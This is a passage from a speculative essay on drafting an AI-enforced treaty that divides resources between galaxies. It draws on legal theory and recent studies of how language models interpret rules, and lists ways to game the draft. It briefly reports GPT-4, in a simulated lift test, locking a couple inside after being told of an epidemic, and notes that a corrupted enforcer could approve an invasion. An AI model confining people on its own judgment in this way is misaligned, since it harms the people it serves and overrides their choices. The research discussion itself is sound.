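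Under the thresholds in the table, an alarm with a 50% chance of being true justifies holding a ship but not destroying anything. A second check that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 10,000 would leave about 10 false alarms a year alongside the 100,000 true ones, which is enough certainty for the strongest response. This works only if the two checks' errors are independent. If both rely on the same telescope, or the same faulty model of how a passing ship corrects its course, the second check adds very little.

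### Vehicles in the park

The doubts discussed so far are about the facts. The enforcer may also know exactly what happened but not whether the agreement forbids it.

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it's unclear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a *penumbra* of debatable cases, which the words alone can't decide. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. His example was a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule was meant to keep it out.

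The rule "No probes may stop in Andromeda" has the same trouble. A working replicator is in the core, while a wrecked one, or a comet that somebody steered, is in the penumbra. The equivalent of Fuller's truck might be a probe that stops to warn the locals about an exploding star. A real case has already arisen on the Moon, where a spacecraft crashed carrying tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions in a dormant state. *Large Language Models and the Treaty Interpretation Game*, from the American Society of International Law (ASIL), asked ChatGPT to answer as an international lawyer whether the tardigrades are "harmful contamination" under the Outer Space Treaty. ChatGPT's analysis was competent but unremarkable.

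Lawyers call a precise instruction, such as a minimum distance in kilometres, a *rule*, and an open one, such as "do not interfere unreasonably", a *standard*. The legal economist Louis Kaplow pointed out that rules take more work to write, while standards take more work each time somebody applies them. Rules are therefore worth the effort for situations that recur often. Launches, heat and dust will recur billions of times, which strongly favours rules for them.

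The rules won't cover every case. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Every real contract is incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything and can't describe some of what they do foresee in a way that an outsider could check. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, concluded that a lot depends on who has *residual control*, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Parties on Earth can renegotiate when they find a gap. After a division they can't, so the text has to specify who decides the cases it doesn't cover. The receiver should have residual control over solid objects and programs, so that new kinds stay out unless the receiver consents. The sender should have it over everything else, since a ban on all unlisted effects would stop most new technology.

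Founders may be tempted to leave more open than they need to. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) explains that ambiguous drafting helps people agree, because each side can sign with its own preferred meaning in mind, and that it leaves room to adapt. Legislatures can draft this way because courts and agencies clarify the text later. In a division of cosmic resources, ambiguity would only postpone the dispute until nobody could settle it.

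### Machines that follow a legal text

Lawyers already study less extreme versions of such an enforcer. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that obey human laws, refusing both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to agents that act for governments. Such an agent follows its government's instructions unless they would breach a designated treaty, and it spends computing time checking this before it acts. To interpret doubtful terms, the paper considers both the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and special rules or tribunals written into the treaty. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the scheme assumes a machine can really reflect on the law and decide to refuse.

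Drafters should also choose each limit on the assumption that the AI will enforce it every time. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and that automatic enforcement can apply rules more aggressively than legislators intended.

Current models do very well when a rule has a definite answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The case concerned a car accident, and the judge had to choose between Kansas law, which capped part of the damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which didn't. Some versions used a rule (apply the law of the place of the accident) and others a standard (apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship"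 to the case). GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it in 52% of cases. The judges seemed reluctant to cap a badly injured woman's compensation, especially under the standard. But the experiment treated the standard as having one correct answer, the state where both people lived, so it is little evidence of how models handle standards that leave the answer open.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the enforcer will show common sense. The study compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rule against what seemed just, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to be just. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's did. That consistency is valuable in an enforcer, but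 an enforcer this rigid would probably destroy the probe with the warning.

Models disagree with each other about vaguer rules. In a study by He and colleagues, five models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 principles, such as showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. Telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed principles. In a separate test, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. It locked a couple in the lift after being told there was an epidemic outside.

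Even a single model can give conflicting verdicts on the same case. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge the same conversations against a whole set of rules at once and against each rule separately. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with 57 rules. The models were almost always more lenient when they saw the whole set. One of the rules they applied more leniently required an AI to act only within an agreed scope, which is close to what the founders would most want an enforcer to obey.

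The wording of a rule can also change an AI's verdict. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote the same requirements in different grammatical forms and found that small, cheap models changed their verdicts between equivalent versions in 11% to 15% of cases. For example, one rule in Korean said that a counsellor must not finish without summarising. A model correctly identified that the counsellor had summarised, but still classified the case as a violation. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of comparable cases, so better models may mostly avoid this problem.

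Agreement wouldn't prove the enforcers were right, since *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found models that repeated the same wrong answer every time. An enforcer also has to look for the relevant facts. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had AI agents pick pictures for websites and merchandise, where only a file's metadata showed whether a picture was free to use. Agents and people infringed copyright at similar rates when nobody mentioned it, but when told to respect it, the agents did so substantially less reliably than the people.

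An enforcer built after superintelligence should be far better than any of these models. The tests are still useful to a drafter, because short, positively worded clauses with an explicit order of priority have almost no downside.

### A court, a panel or a bargain

Any draft will leave some ambiguity. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests that a court of humans or AIs could resolve it. The watchman could also simulate a panel of people to see what they would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers, in proportion to their power. A commenter on the post thought fuzzier rules might work with an impartial judge who is hard to sway, but doubted that even a well-aligned AI would be better than an impartial human. These suggestions were made for one planet. Enforcers in different galaxies have to reach the same answer without conferring,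 or a ship that leaves the Milky Way lawfully may be treated as an invader when it arrives.

A single court in our galaxy would be too slow, because a question from Andromeda and the reply would take five million years. A court in each galaxy would be quicker, but their rulings would diverge. Suppose each court gives the intended answer to 95% of doubtful yes-or-no questions, independently of the other. The two courts would then agree on 90.5% of questions, and their chance of agreeing on 100 in a row would be about one in 22,000. Precedent would make this worse, because each court would base later rulings on its own earlier mistakes.

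A *simulated panel* does better, because identical software with identical input gives identical output. There is some evidence that a simulation could capture human judgment. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) examines whether AI can predict what ordinary people consider reasonable. In one comparison described in the workshop proceedings, models judging negligence gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, as people do. In other cases the models differed from people. The bigger problem across galaxies is the input, because each enforcer would describe a case from its own measurements and in its own words, and small differences could change the panel's verdict. A fixed form with numbers in every field would help, though two enforcers that measure 99% and 101% of a limit will still disagree. Holders could also run their own copy of the panel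 millions of times until they found a story it accepted.

The *hypothetical bargain* depends on how much power each party has. Each enforcer's news of the other galaxy is millions of years old, so the two would put different numbers into the same formula. Using each party's power at the signing would fix this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more basic objection in its critique of the Plan A scenario, in which countries ban a risky practice if a majority "weighted by bargaining clout" considers it unsafe. It argues that agreements are supposed to constrain bargaining, not just provide another way to exert force. That seems right here too, since weak holders sign a division largely to avoid being outweighed later.

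Enforcers may find it easier to coordinate on a rule's literal meaning than on any of these. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, had pairs of people apply rules and rewarded them for giving the same answer without communicating. This made them follow a rule's literal meaning more closely, since each could expect the other to do the same. *Can Legal Interpretation Be a Coordination Game?* discusses the objection that the two sides of a contract dispute usually want opposite readings and so aren't trying to coordinate. That is true of holders, but enforcers have no stake in the outcome and want only to match each other. A literal approach also seems to resist special pleading. In two experiments with laypeople and legal practitioners, Katz found that sympathy for a litigant swayed people less when they were told to read the law by its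 plain meaning.

A workable order would be to apply the literal text first, then consult a simulated panel with a fixed form, then apply the default for silence. The panel should only choose between possible readings of the text. Miles's *Implied Terms in Treaties* argues that international law has a similar restriction, under which unwritten terms can come only from interpreting the written ones. Reducing how often the enforcers need to agree would also help. The enforcer at the source could make the final decision about each launch and send a signed copy of it with the ship, while the enforcer at the destination decided about anything the ship did on arrival. However, a corrupted enforcer at the source could then sign an approval for an invasion fleet.

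Giving the enforcers different designs is a defence against shared bugs, but Forethought warns that using more designs raises the chance that one of them is flawed. Enforcers with different designs would presumably also interpret the text in more ways.

### Four ways to game the draft

**Splitting.** Suppose a holder may send each neighbour 10⁻⁷ W/m² of excess heat. If it splits into fifty partners who each send a neighbour 90% of that, together they deliver 45 times the limit, though each partner complies. A clause against this could say: *The limit applies to the total arriving in a share. Each holder has a fixed fraction of it, and a holder that divides itself divides its fraction.* The enforcer then has to trace heat to its sources, and newcomers have to buy an allowance from an existing holder.

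A holder can also split harm between kinds of effect, for example by keeping heat, dust and radio noise each at 90% of its limit. American workplace rules for mixtures of air pollutants express each pollutant as a fraction of its own limit and require the fractions to add up to no more than one. Under a similar rule, a holder that used 60% of its heat allowance could use only 40% of its dust allowance. This would forbid some harmless combinations, so the rule should cover only effects that damage the same things.

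**Using a third party.** Holder A gives a launcher to C, which owns only one asteroid and has little to lose, and C sends the probes. The definition can cover this case by adding that *a holder is responsible for acts that it orders, pays for or equips*. Unrestricted, "equips" would make a steel seller responsible for the use of any launcher built with its steel. The founders could limit the word to a list of dangerous goods, such as launchers and replicators, but the enforcer would still have to read trade contracts, and the list would go out of date.

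**Provoking a violation.** A jams the navigation of B's ship, so the ship strays into A's share and stops there. A then demands compensation. The clause needs two parts: *An effect does not count against a holder to the extent that the complainant caused it. No remedy may leave a complainant better off than if nothing had happened.* The enforcer should still stop such a ship. The second part also prevents real victims from receiving damages beyond their loss, which weakens the deterrent when some offenders escape. Any further penalty would have to go to somebody else, perhaps the holders jointly.

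**Becoming fragile.** A holder could build something easily disturbed and then accuse its neighbours of encroachment. Fixed limits on light already prevent this with a delicate telescope, but the rule that passing ships must keep their distance from a neighbour's machinery is easier to abuse. If the distance is 10 billion kilometres, about 350,000 small machines could close a border one light-year square, and a replicator could build that many in 19 doublings. The clause could be: *Machinery added after the signing has a protected zone only if it leaves the agreed lanes open.* Holders would lose the use of the lanes, and ships would be easier to ambush because their routes would be known.

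Each clause also makes the text longer, and Liao and colleagues found that longer sets of rules weaken each rule. The founders should leave out a clause if the trick it prevents would do the victim very little harm.

### Trying to break it first

AI can help find weak points in the draft before anyone signs it. In a study by He and colleagues, a model applied each rule using 12 methods of interpretation, and the rule was then rewritten until the verdicts agreed more often. Liao and colleagues added an opponent that searches for cases where the verdicts split. Two of the resulting sets of rules gained an explicit order of priority and some exemptions. They made the verdicts consistent in about a fifth of the test cases where they hadn't been before, but made them inconsistent in another 4%. People should check the changes, because a rewrite can remove a disagreement by changing the rule's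 purpose.

To test a draft division, each founder could have its own AI look for profitable loopholes in the others' clauses. Testing typical cases isn't enough. If 10,000 of them produce no dispute, the founders can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 such cases would, but that estimate doesn't cover the unusual cases a cheat would look for.

A drafter could put these questions to every clause:

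- Can the enforcer reach a verdict with its own instruments before the loss becomes permanent?
- Does the clause give a quantity, a unit, a place to measure it and a period to average over?
- Is it short and positively worded, and does it say which clause wins in a conflict?
- How probable must a violation be before each response, and which responses can the enforcer undo?
- How many false alarms a year would it cause across all the shares?
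- Who wins if the text is silent, and whose verdict is final?
- What would a holder gain by splitting up, hiring somebody, provoking a neighbour or becoming fragile?

The founders should also agree on the right answers to some test cases before they see the draft's answers. In the table, "yes" means encroachment. The limit test allows each holder 10⁻⁷ W/m² of excess heat, 10⁻³ W/m² of aimed light, and one tonne of matter per century entering or leaving a share. The harm test requires both a crossing and interference. The combined draft uses the crossing test for stops and programs and the limit test for heat, light and dust. It also includes the clauses above and the cap on dangerous experiments.

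| Case | Crossing test | Harm test | Limit test | Combined draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laser delivers 1.9 billion W/m² to a neighbour's planet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stray probe stops and takes 100 kg from a worthless asteroid | Yes | No, unless it copies itself | No | Yes |
| The glow of the Milky Way's swarms reaches Andromeda | Yes | Only if the holder's wish for darkness counts | No | No |
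| An aimed signal carries an unrequested program that nobody has run | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A 5 kg probe passes through at a safe distance without braking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fifty partners each send 90% of the permitted heat | Yes | Perhaps, but hard to prove against any one of them | No | Yes |
| 100 kg of corrosive dust ruins a neighbour's mirrors | Yes | Yes | No | Only if corrosive dust has its own limit |
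| An experiment at home has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying both galaxies | No | No | No | Yes, if it exceeds the cap or is on the banned list |
| Machines around a holder's share turn back every ship it launches | No, since nothing enters | No | No | Only if the draft grants a right of passage |
| A jams B's ship, which strays into A's share and stops | Yes, by B | No | No | Yes, by A |
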